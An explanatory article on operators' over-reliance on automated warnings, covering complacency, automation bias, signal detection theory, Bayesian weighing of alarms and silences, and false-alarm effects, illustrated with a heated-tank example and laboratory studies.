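# Over-reliance on Automated Warnings and Weak Cues in Human–Automation Interaction

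## Alarms, cues and the operator's task

Over-reliance on automated warnings is a problem in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines and how to design machines for their users. It arises wherever a machine does the routine work and a person, the operator, supervises it, such as on flight decks and ships' bridges, in the control rooms of chemical plants and power stations, and at hospital bedsides. Most such systems give warnings, and operators can come to rely on these instead of monitoring the system themselves. Operators then miss problems that set off no warning, and they sometimes act on false warnings.

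A supervising operator watches a process, notices when it departs from what it should be doing, works out what the departure means, and acts. The action may be a small adjustment, taking over by hand, shutting the process down or calling someone more experienced. Machines can do part of the monitoring as well as part of the controlling, and Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum on airline cockpits, treated these as two independent dimensions. An autopilot automates control and leaves the pilot to monitor it, while a warning system automates monitoring, so that the machine monitors the pilot. By 1980 warning systems had grown piecemeal, because manufacturers tended to add a device for whatever condition had played a part in the last serious accident. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and caution alerts, and the 747 had 455.

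### A gauge with an alarm

Suppose one operator looks after a heated tank. A controller holds the liquid near 70 degrees by varying the flow of cooling water, and a gauge shows the temperature. The hazard is overheating, so an alarm with its own sensor sounds if the temperature passes 90.

A **warning** (also "alarm" or "alert") is the signal an automated system produces when its readings meet its test for a hazard. **Silence** is the absence of a warning from a system that should give one when there is a hazard. A silent alarm is some evidence that the tank is not overheating, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the alarm fails.

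A **cue** is any sign in the instruments, the surroundings or messages from other people that bears on the system's state. A warning is a cue, and so is the absence of one. Other cues include the position of a gauge's needle, the sound of the cooling pump and a remark from the previous shift that the pump had been running rough. Many cues are **weak**, meaning that they only slightly favour one explanation over another or are hard to notice. If the needle is at 74 instead of its usual 70, the pump may be failing, but the afternoon may just be warm. A cue that is hard to notice can still be informative. A change in the pump's pitch, for example, might mean a great deal to a mechanic but be barely audible over the ventilation.

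**Raw data** are the readings and views that let an operator check independently whether a warning, or the absence of one, is correct. The gauge provides such a check only because the alarm has a separate sensor. If both used the same sensor and it stuck at 70, the gauge would still read 70 and the alarm would stay silent while the tank boiled, so an operator who compared them would find no disagreement.

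At any moment the tank is overheating or it is not, and the alarm is sounding or it is not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Tank | Alarm | Outcome | If the operator goes along with the alarm | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | Sounds | Hit | Compliance: cools the tank, rightly | None |
| Overheating | Silent | Miss | Reliance: does nothing | Omission error |
| Normal | Sounds | False alarm | Compliance: cools a tank that is not hot | Commission error |
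| Normal | Silent | Correct silence | Reliance: does nothing, rightly | None |

The **hit rate** is the share of real hazards that trigger a warning, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of safe situations that trigger one. The operator most needs to know the **predictive value**, the probability that a particular warning or silence is correct. This depends on both rates and on the **base rate**, which is how often the hazard occurs overall. When hazards are rare, most warnings can be false even if the alarm is sensitive.

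Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes **compliance**, which is acting as though a hazard exists when a warning sounds, from **reliance**, which is acting as though all is well when no warning sounds. Both terms describe behaviour without assuming its cause. An earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had hinted at the distinction. Students looking for a visual signal kept responding to an on-off warning light even when it carried no valid information. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on trust in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* and found that people's reported trust in a machine is a poor guide to how they use it. Some report high trust but choose manual control, while others report low trust but still depend on a poor system, particularly when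 they are busy. Misses mainly reduce reliance, and false alarms mainly reduce compliance.

An alarm is useful only if the operator sometimes complies with its warnings or relies on its silence, so neither behaviour is a fault in itself. **Over-reliance** is depending on an automated system more than its accuracy in the situation justifies. Drnec and colleagues use the term only for trusting silence too much and call trusting warnings too much "over-compliance", but the wider sense, which covers both, is common.

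Two kinds of error follow from the wrong cells of the table. An **omission error** is a failure to respond to a problem because the automated system did not report it. A **commission error** is following a wrong warning or recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of experiments, also counts following the machine without checking other available information as a commission error. An operator may cool the tank without looking at the gauge, or may look, see 70, and cool it anyway.

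A commission error does not prove that the operator was careless. Wiener and Curry describe a DC-9 taking off from Denver whose stall warning, a violent shaking of the control column, went off at about 150 knots, just as the aircraft reached the speed for lifting its nose. Airspeed and pitch were normal. The crew abandoned the takeoff, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. It was severely damaged, and some people were injured, but no one died. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before. Their response has the form of a commission error, yet Wiener and Curry thought the crew probably had little choice but to treat the warning as genuine, because they had a split second to decide and the alternative was to take off in an aircraft that might not fly.

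### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Pilots and investigators worried that reliable machines made people slack well before anyone tested this in experiments. In 1976, the coding manual for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which US flight crews report incidents, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that could lead to a loss of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Prinzel, 2002, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*). Wiener and Curry printed a letter from a flight training manager who had noticed "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these pilots moved to the older 707 to train as captains, the airline had to double their en-route training time. This is one manager's impression, and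 it concerns flying skill and attitude as much as monitoring.

Wiener and Curry mostly raised questions for research. They asked under what conditions operators use a warning system as their primary means of detecting trouble when its designers intended it as a backup, and whether this was sound practice. They also asked whether "smart" alarms, which suppress obvious false alarms and rank the rest, might need logic too complicated for operators to check, and so lead to over-reliance. In 1981 Wiener defined complacency as a psychological state marked by "a low index of suspicion". The word appeared often in incident reports and accident analyses, and he proposed that researchers study complacency so that countermeasures could be developed. One of the first experiments on complacency was a 1989 study of simulated air traffic control.

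Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London who was mainly concerned with process plants, made an argument in *Ironies of Automation* that the field still uses. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

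Automation makes it harder both to monitor a process and to take over control of it. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of the process, which fade when people do not use them. It also requires a sense of what the process is currently doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this sense. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act with much less of it.

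Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. She then asked who notices when the alarm itself is not working. Operators are unlikely to notice if the equipment has behaved acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

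She saw two further difficulties. Plants install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, so the operator cannot check in real time that a fast computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. In the tank example, the controller opens the cooling valve further as the pump weakens, and the gauge still reads 70. The needle moves only once the valve is fully open and the controller can't increase the cooling any further. Until then, the evidence of the fault is in the valve's position, which the operator may have no reason to check.

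The words "humanly impossible" went somewhat beyond the evidence of the time. Wiener and Curry had pointed out that vigilance research dealt mainly with perception, such as detecting a light, whereas a pilot monitoring fuel has to work out whether it will last from speed, distance and rate of burn. They considered it an open question whether performance on that kind of monitoring also declines over time. Bainbridge herself conceded that manual operators may be equally poor at noticing changes in variables they are not controlling. On that reading, automation matters because it removes the operator's reason for looking. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, still use "irony" in her sense, for a solution that increases the problem, and apply it to training, procedures and design as well as automation.

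SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, records the objection that the word has no precise definition and only seems to explain an accident. The criticism is fair when investigators infer complacency from a missed problem. A more usable definition is that **complacency** means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. If the tank alarm fails once in ten years and a missed overheating would spoil one batch, an operator who reads the gauge once an hour may be checking often enough, even if they happen to miss an overheating. If a missed overheating would burst the tank, the same hourly check could be complacent. This definition is difficult to apply because someone has to work out the right rate of checking, and after an accident almost any rate seems too low.

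### Automation bias

In 1996 Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, defined **automation bias** as using automated cues as a mental shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking and processing information. They drew on the view in judgement research that people generally prefer the option that takes the least mental effort. Their definition covered both omission and commission errors.

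Skitka's report describes a task much like the tank, in which students tracked a target on a screen while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events as they happened but failed to announce six out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, against 0.2 for students without it, though the aided group did better across all 100 events. The aided students had been warned that the aid was fallible and on average thought it less reliable than it was, so they did not miss those events because they believed it was perfect.

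Complacency concerns how often the operator checks, while automation bias concerns what the operator bases a judgement on. Either can occur without the other. A tank operator who reads the gauge every two hours, when every ten minutes would be right, is complacent even if the alarm never fails. An operator who hears the alarm, reads a normal 70 on a gauge known to be sound and opens the emergency cooling anyway has checked often enough but shows automation bias by following the alarm over the gauge.

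Researchers came to treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, chiefly because of omission errors. If a tank overheats while the alarm is silent and nobody looks at the gauge, the operator has both checked too little and relied on the alarm instead of judging the tank's condition. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the two bodies of work, which had mostly developed separately, and proposed a single model of both, centred on attention. It found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

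The case for a common cause is weaker for commission errors. Inattention explains why an operator never looked at the gauge, but it less easily explains why an operator read the gauge and discounted it. Skitka tried to separate inattention from discounting with written scenarios that made the automated and other information equally prominent, so that errors could not be explained by a failure to seek out the contrary evidence.

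Current usage is often looser. In the policy paper *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) call automation bias the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which makes it nearly a synonym for over-reliance. That definition may be adequate for policy, but it does not distinguish an operator who did not look from one who looked and then deferred to the system.

### From a cue to a response

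The difference matters because several things must happen before a cue can prevent anything. Suppose the tank's pump is failing, the needle is at 74 and the alarm is silent. How strongly the reading suggests a failure depends on the base rate of pump failures and on the **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times more probable the reading is if the pump is failing than if it is not. After a run of warm afternoons the ratio may be close to one, which makes the reading weak evidence. However strong the evidence is, the operator has to notice the reading while doing other work, with no alarm to prompt a look, and then weigh it against the silence of an alarm that may have been right for years.

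Operators also bring a **prior interpretation**, the account of the situation they already hold when a new cue arrives. If the previous shift blamed the high reading on the weather, 74 fits that account, 76 an hour later fits it nearly as well, and the pump's rough sound can be taken for how it has always sounded. Remedies work on particular steps, so a display that draws the eye to the gauge could help an operator who had stopped looking at it but would do little for one who had read it every ten minutes and blamed the weather each time.

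## What an alarm or a silence is worth as evidence

How worried the tank operator should be by a faint sign of trouble depends partly on how much the alarm's silence should reassure them. Probability theory gives the answer from three figures: how often the tank overheats, how often the alarm catches it, and how often the alarm sounds when the tank is not overheating. Researchers call this the normative account because it describes how an ideal operator would weigh the evidence. Real operators seldom know the figures exactly, but the calculation gives a standard for judging what they do.

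### Sensitivity and threshold

The tank alarm sounds when its sensor's reading crosses a set level, but the sensor may read several degrees above or below the liquid's true temperature. The peak readings from many shifts form two bell curves, a lower one for shifts when the tank stays safe and a higher one for shifts when it overheats. The curves overlap, so some readings could come from either kind of shift.

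Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to measure how well receivers picked out radio signals from noise, and psychologists soon applied it to human observers. The theory separates two properties of a detector (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, 2000). **Sensitivity** is how far apart the distributions of readings for hazardous and safe states lie, which determines how well the detector can tell the two states apart. The **threshold**, or criterion, is the reading at which the alarm sounds. A designer can move the threshold by changing a setting, but improving sensitivity generally takes a better sensor, better processing or more time to collect readings.

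The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the tank alarm has H = 0.95 and F = 0.05, then d′ is 1.645 + 1.645, or about 3.3. Some detectors are much more sensitive. The specification for ASDE-X, a system that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground at airports, required it to detect at least 90% of targets with at most one false alarm in a million. Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari (2002), in *Framework for Evaluation of Human-System Issues with ASDE-X*, put the resulting d′ at 6 or more.

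While sensitivity stays fixed, a designer can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. Lowering the tank alarm's threshold until it catches 99% of overheatings raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 17%. Raising the threshold until the alarm sounds on only 1% of safe shifts reduces the share of overheatings it catches to about 83%. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) set a simulated cockpit alert at two thresholds, with nearly the same sensitivity at each. The lower threshold cut misses from 10 to 4 in 46 real conflicts between aircraft and raised false alarms from 10 to 16 in 34 harmless encounters.

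Designers typically set a low alarm threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The ground proximity warning system on the Boeing 767, for example, had a threshold that produced a fairly high false-alarm rate in a model of steep terrain. A higher threshold would have missed more real dangers.

Signal detection theory assumes that a hazard is either present or absent, but many hazards come in degrees. US rules define a conflict between two aircraft as a separation of less than 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. According to Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, a controller may treat 8 miles as urgent when many aircraft are climbing and descending, yet be unconcerned by 6 miles in level cruise. They therefore grade both the hazard and the response from 0 to 1, so an alert can count partly as a hit and partly as a false alarm. Hit and false-alarm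 rates depend partly on where the analyst sets the threshold for a hazard, and an alert about aircraft 6 miles apart may have been useful even if it counts as false.

### Bayes' rule for an alarm and for a silence

Suppose the tank overheats in 1 shift out of 1,000, and the alarm has H = 0.95 and F = 0.05. With three shifts a day, the tank overheats about once every eleven months, and the alarm sounds falsely about once a week.

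Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hazard once new evidence has come in. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before any evidence, the base rate here gives odds of 1 to 999 that a shift is hazardous. An alarm occurs in a share H of hazardous shifts and a share F of safe ones, so its likelihood ratio is H/F. Silence occurs in the remaining shifts of each kind, so its likelihood ratio is (1 − H)/(1 − F).

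The likelihood ratio for an alarm is 0.95/0.05 = 19, which raises the odds from 1:999 to 19:999, a probability of about 1.9%. For silence, the ratio is 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, which lowers the odds from 1:999 to 1:18,981, a risk of about 1 in 19,000.

Counting shifts gives the same result. In a million shifts the tank overheats 1,000 times, and the alarm sounds for 950 of these and misses 50. It also sounds in 49,950 of the 999,000 safe shifts. So 950 of the 50,900 alarms are correct, and 50 of the 949,100 silences are wrong.

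An alarm that is right 1.9% of the time is still informative, because it raises the risk nineteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.9%. The risk remains low because it started so low.

Suppose the operator hears the pump running rougher than usual. This is a weak cue, but if it is ten times as likely in a shift when the tank overheats as in one when it does not, its likelihood ratio is 10. If the alarm is silent, the odds of overheating are then 10 to 18,981, a risk of about 1 in 1,900. The operator who hears the pump and trusts the silent alarm is right to think that the tank is probably fine.

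### The base-rate problem

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that when a hazard is rare, even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds give mostly false warnings.

Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari give an example from airport runways. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. Between 1997 and 2000, US airports with control towers had about five incursions per million takeoffs and landings. Suppose a warning system misses only 1 real conflict in 1,000 and gives a false alarm in only 1 safe operation in 1,000. In a million operations it would produce about 1,005 alerts, of which 5 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would still leave 100 false alerts for every 5 real ones. The system would wrongly stay silent about once in 200 million operations.

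In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed analytically that the probability of a collision given an alarm can be quite low, even when the system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. Collisions are rare, so only a small proportion of alarms would represent true collision scenarios. Some alarm systems had already achieved such rates, and inexpensive, reliable radars and algorithms for particular types of crash, such as rear-end collisions, had made it practical to warn drivers directly. The paper concluded that the low proportion of true alarms could make these systems less effective, because experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings. The argument applies to any detector whose false-alarm rate is not far below the base rate of the hazard.

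As faults become rarer, alarms tend to become less reliable and silences more reliable. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, varied only how often faults occurred in a simulated quality-control task. When faults were rare, 10% of alarms and 98% of silences were correct. When faults were common, 90% of alarms and 41% of silences were correct.

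Laboratory figures can therefore mislead. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half of all products were faulty, and 90% of the alarms from a system with a d′ of 2.6 were correct. If 1 product in 1,000 were faulty, about 0.9% of the same system's alarms would be correct.

A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are correct, but the alarm also misses more real events. The table shows the tank alarm at four thresholds, with the sensor and the base rate unchanged.

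| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are correct | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.6% | 1 in 83,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.9% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 0.83 | 0.01 | 7.7% | 1 in 5,900 |
| 0.58 | 0.001 | 37% | 1 in 2,400 |

Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari suggest that designers could aim for a set predictive value, such as 8 real alerts in 10, but warn that this may cause too many misses. The tank alarm would have this problem, because making 80% of its alarms correct would require a threshold so high that it missed about seven overheatings in ten. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same limit for systems that flag suspects among large populations. The predictive value approaches 100% as the threshold rises, but by then the system flags hardly anyone.

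The false-alarm rate and the base rate must also refer to the same unit. A 5% false-alarm rate per shift is a minor nuisance, but the same rate per check would be intolerable if the system checked every second. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested a method of warning drivers about hidden hazards from sound. The method sets its alarm threshold to catch as many hazards as possible without exceeding a maximum false-alarm rate. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% per time window produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. These hourly figures are rough because they are extrapolated from 6, 11 and 27 false alarms in about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

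### Silence from a sensor that cannot detect the hazard

The calculation for silence assumed that the alarm catches 95% of overheatings, but that figure is an average and may not apply to a particular overheating. If the sensor sits near the bottom of the tank and a failing pump lets a hot layer form at the top, the sensor does not detect the layer, and the alarm is no more likely to sound than in a safe shift. The hit rate for this hazard falls to the false-alarm rate, 0.05. The likelihood ratio of silence is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so silence gives the operator no evidence about whether a hot layer has formed.

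Assume that this kind of overheating, which the sensor cannot detect, also has a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The silence is then no evidence against it, and the rough pump alone gives odds of 10 to 999, a risk of about 1 in 100. An operator who believes the sensor can detect the fault and gives the silence its usual weight arrives at 1 in 1,900, understating the risk about nineteenfold. Similarly, the surveillance system at New York's LaGuardia airport could not track the trucks involved in a runway accident there.

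Operators often know only that some hazards escape the sensor. If one overheating in ten is undetectable, the overall hit rate is 0.86, and the risk after silence is about 1 in 6,800 instead of 1 in 19,000. Because the alarm catches most of the detectable overheatings, about two-thirds of those that happen in silence would be undetectable, although undetectable ones make up only a tenth of the total.

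A single published hit rate can hide such gaps. For the airport system, Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari recommended measuring detection separately for different geometries, airport layouts and weather. They also noted that a system's own recordings cannot supply its miss rate, because a target it fails to detect leaves no entry, so someone has to watch the runway and count the targets. False alarms are obvious to everyone who has to deal with them, so an operator's experience is a much better guide to F than to H.

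A warning that comes too late for anyone to act on is a miss for the system as a whole. Silence in the first minute after a suspected fault would have begun is weaker evidence against the fault than silence after ten minutes, because the alarm has had less time to respond.

### Cues that share a sensor

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the alarm and the cue are independent given the tank's true state. Among shifts when the tank overheats, the cue must be equally common whether or not the alarm sounds, and the same must hold among safe shifts. Otherwise, the multiplication counts some of the evidence twice.

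The clearest failure occurs when a gauge uses the alarm's own sensor. If the alarm is silent and the gauge reads a normal 70, an operator who treats the gauge as independent evidence with the same accuracy as the alarm multiplies the odds of overheating by 1/19 twice and gets a risk of about 1 in 360,000. The true risk is still 1 in 19,000. The same mistake overstates the risk when the alarm sounds. If the shared gauge then reads 95, double counting puts the probability of overheating at about 27%, when the evidence supports 1.9%.

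Separate sensors can be partly dependent as well. Two thermometers on the same sunlit wall will both read high on a hot afternoon. In such cases the correct ratio for the second cue is the one that applies given the first:

joint ratio for silence and cue = (1 − H)/(1 − F) × P(cue | hazard, silence)/P(cue | no hazard, silence)

The ratio of 10 for the rough pump therefore has to come from shifts when the alarm was silent. If the alarm tends to miss slow overheatings, and these cause less pump noise, the ratio in those shifts would be below 10. If the alarm misses exactly the overheatings that pump failures cause, the ratio would be above 10. Raw data are most useful when they come from a sensor that is separate from the alarm's and fails for different reasons.

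### When a small probability justifies action

Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as on the probability. Let M be the extra loss if the tank overheats and the operator does nothing, compared with responding in time, and let N be the cost of responding when nothing is wrong. Responding is worthwhile on average if

odds of the hazard × M/N > 1

Suppose a needless shutdown spoils a batch worth $1,000 and a missed overheating causes $1 million of damage. M/N is 1,000.

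| Evidence | Risk of overheating | Odds × 1,000 | Shut down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 in 54 | 19 | Yes |
| Silence | 1 in 19,000 | 0.05 | No |
| Silence and rough pump | 1 in 1,900 | 0.5 | No |
| Silence that carries no information, and rough pump | 1 in 100 | 10 | Yes |

The operator should shut the tank down when the alarm sounds, even if the alarm is wrong 98 times in 100. The operator should also shut it down when the pump sounds rough, even with a 99% chance that nothing is wrong, if the sensor cannot detect the fault that the sound suggests. In that case the sensor's silence is not evidence against the fault, and an operator who gives it the usual weight will leave the tank running.

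Shutting down is seldom the only option. Manzey and colleagues point out that an operator who can reach other information may comply with an alarm, ignore it or cross-check it first. Checking costs much less than shutting down. If walking over to read an independent gauge costs $5 of the operator's time, M/N for the walk is 200,000. After silence and a rough pump the product is about 105, so the check is well worth making if the gauge would reveal overheating in time to stop it. Even after silence alone the product is above 10, which justifies at least one look per shift. Judging whether an operator who looks less often is complacent requires this kind of calculation.

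A needless response can be dangerous. For the DC-9 crew at Denver, abandoning the takeoff at high speed also risked an accident, and M and N were both large. The rule still applies, but small errors in estimating M or N can change the answer.

If every alarm carries the same evidence and the operator cannot check any of them, the operator should respond to all of them or to none, depending on their predictive value and the consequences of each kind of error. Manzey and colleagues call this extreme responding. People often do otherwise, for example by responding to a share of alarms that roughly matches the share they believe to be true.

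Designers make the same calculation when they set the threshold. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) note in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that the best setting depends on the probability of the hazard, the costs of errors and the payoffs of correct responses. The alarm should sound when the likelihood ratio of the sensor's reading exceeds the odds against the hazard multiplied by N/M. For the tank, that is 999 × 1/1,000, or almost exactly 1. The two bell curves cross at this point, where H = 0.95 and F = 0.05. The correct setting for this sensor at these costs therefore produces about 53 false alarms for every true one, as long as the operator keeps responding to all of them.

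## False alarms and the decision to respond

Operators who get many false alarms, as the tank operator would, tend to respond more slowly, then less often, and sometimes not at all. Researchers call this decline the **cry-wolf effect**, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming when he called.

### From delay to disregard

After a few weeks of false alarms, the tank operator may read the gauge before shutting the tank down. This can be an improvement if the gauge has its own sensor and the tank heats slowly, because a $5 walk to read it avoids a needless $1,000 shutdown after about 53 of every 54 alarms. Waiting can also give the operator better evidence. Wickens and Colcombe expected that pilots who responded late to a traffic alert might judge conflicts more accurately, because the paths of two aircraft become easier to predict as they get closer. Delay is harmful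 when the hazard develops faster than the operator can check.

Operators who cannot check whether an alarm is true often respond to about the share of alarms they believe are true, a habit that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) called probability matching. This is a poor strategy when every alarm looks alike. An operator who knows that 1 tank alarm in 54 is true, and shuts down after 1 in 54, will nearly always pick the wrong one. At the costs used earlier, this operator loses about $18,300 per alarm on average, compared with about $980 for shutting down every time and $18,700 for ignoring every alarm.

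Some operators go further and switch the alarm off. An operator who only ignores an alarm can still reconsider when it coincides with another cue, such as a rough-sounding pump. Switching it off removes that chance. It also means that silence is no longer evidence that nothing is wrong, and the next shift may not know the alarm is off.

This decline does not always occur. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, some students kept responding to a worthless warning, and they found it hardest to ignore when the display combined it with the reading they were judging.

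### Do false alarms also reduce reliance?

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms should erode compliance and misses should erode reliance. An ideal operator bases compliance on the share of alarms that are correct and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. If the tank alarm often sounds falsely but never misses an overheating, the operator has a reason to check each alarm but no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm is silent.

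Experiments with simulated drone flights had already suggested that people do not behave this way. Eye tracking showed that pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms looked more at the gauges it monitored and less at their other tasks. These experiments typically included only two or three errors of one kind, so Dixon and colleagues designed a stronger test. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge's permitted range changed with each 30-second trial. The needle left that range in half of the 80 trials, and the students pressed a key when they noticed.

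One group had no aid. The others heard a synthesised voice when their aid detected a failure, and they knew in advance whether the aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. One imperfect aid made 32 false alarms and the other made 32 misses.

| Group | Correct alarms | Correct silences | Seconds to report a failure | Students' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | None given | None given | 0.91 | 3.03 |
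| Perfect aid | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Aid with false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Aid with misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

The response times are for failures that the aid announced, or for the matching trials in the group without an aid. Students with the miss-prone aid behaved as Meyer predicted. They responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid did, but they kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, and their tracking suffered.

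False alarms reduced compliance, as predicted. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took longer to report a real failure than students with no aid, probably because they checked the gauge after the voice spoke. They still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. But false alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so the students did not need to check the gauge until they heard the voice. Yet their tracking error before any failure or alarm averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. The same pattern held in trials in which the aid stayed silent throughout.

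Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. The evidence is good for the detection task but weaker for reliance, because the miss-prone group's tracking error of 182 did not differ significantly from 243, and each group had only eight students. The paper offers several possible reasons why false alarms affect reliance. The extra alarms may have interrupted the tracking. People also notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could lower their trust in the whole system. Or the students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, although their slow responses suggest this did not help much.

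The difference in how noticeable false alarms and misses are cannot be the whole explanation. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred grids of digits for a 3. A red or green cue appeared before each image, and the students learned after each answer whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alarms. Compliance with the red cue was about the same whether 75% or 95% of green cues were correct. But reliance on the green cue depended on how accurate the red cue was. When only 75% of red cues were correct, the students gave no weight to green cues, even though 90% of them were correct. With 15 students per condition, the experiment could have been too small to detect a slight effect of misses on compliance.

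Another possibility is that people fear missing a hazard more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about a system makes them look for themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, gave 72 students a similar task and let them give up two points for a second look at the image. Some students believed they were screening for cancer, others that they were sorting two types of tissue. When 60% of alarms and 80% of silences were correct, the screening group often looked again after both, while the sorting group did so much less. Even when alarms and silences were equally accurate, students re-checked silences more often. This supports the fear explanation, though the same difference appeared in the sorting task, where the experimenters had tried to remove any reason to fear misses more than false alarms.

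Wickens and Colcombe reached a more favourable view of false alarms. When they lowered the threshold of their traffic alert, pilots complied with it less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at a concurrent tracking task. Predictive values help to reconcile these results with those of Dixon and colleagues. The lower threshold reduced the share of alerts that were correct only from 78% to 72%, and it raised the share of silences that were correct from 71% to 82%. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, only 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were correct. A moderate number of extra false alarms may be worth accepting to reduce misses, at least when the hazard is as common as it was in these experiments.

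### When an aid stops helping

An aid can be so inaccurate that people do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments and estimated that this happens when the aid's reliability, the share of its alarms and silences that are correct, is below about 70%. Their standard error was 14 percentage points, so the true threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 97%. Bartlett and McCarley later compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable (*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*). The two more reliable aids improved people's performance and the 60% aid did not, which is consistent with the estimate but does little to narrow it.

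The 70% figure does not apply to rare hazards, because the hazard was usually present in about half of the trials in the experiments described here. By the same measure, the tank alarm is 95% reliable, although 98% of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable, because the tank overheats in only 1 shift in 1,000.

A single reliability figure also combines false alarms and misses, which have different effects. Both imperfect aids in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues were 60% reliable. Students detected failures significantly less well with the false-alarm-prone aid than with no aid, but not with the miss-prone aid. Using the gauge, they caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone aid missed, but their tracking got worse.

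Raw data can make a weak aid useful if the operator has time to use them. Wiczorek and Meyer cite experiments, including one by Manzey and colleagues, in which people who could look up the underlying information cross-checked most alarms from an unreliable system instead of ignoring them. The aid then prompts operators to check the data, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking.

People are not good at judging when an aid is worth using. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, 80 students inspected products with an aid that was either more or less sensitive than they were. They underused the better aid and still used the worse one. Their confidence in their own judgement was about as high as their trust in the better aid, although the aid was clearly more accurate.

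### False alarms that people tolerate

Air traffic controllers see many unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that in US centres handling aircraft en route, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were unnecessary. In the airspace around airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. The estimates depend partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they may include some alerts that controllers were wrong to ignore.

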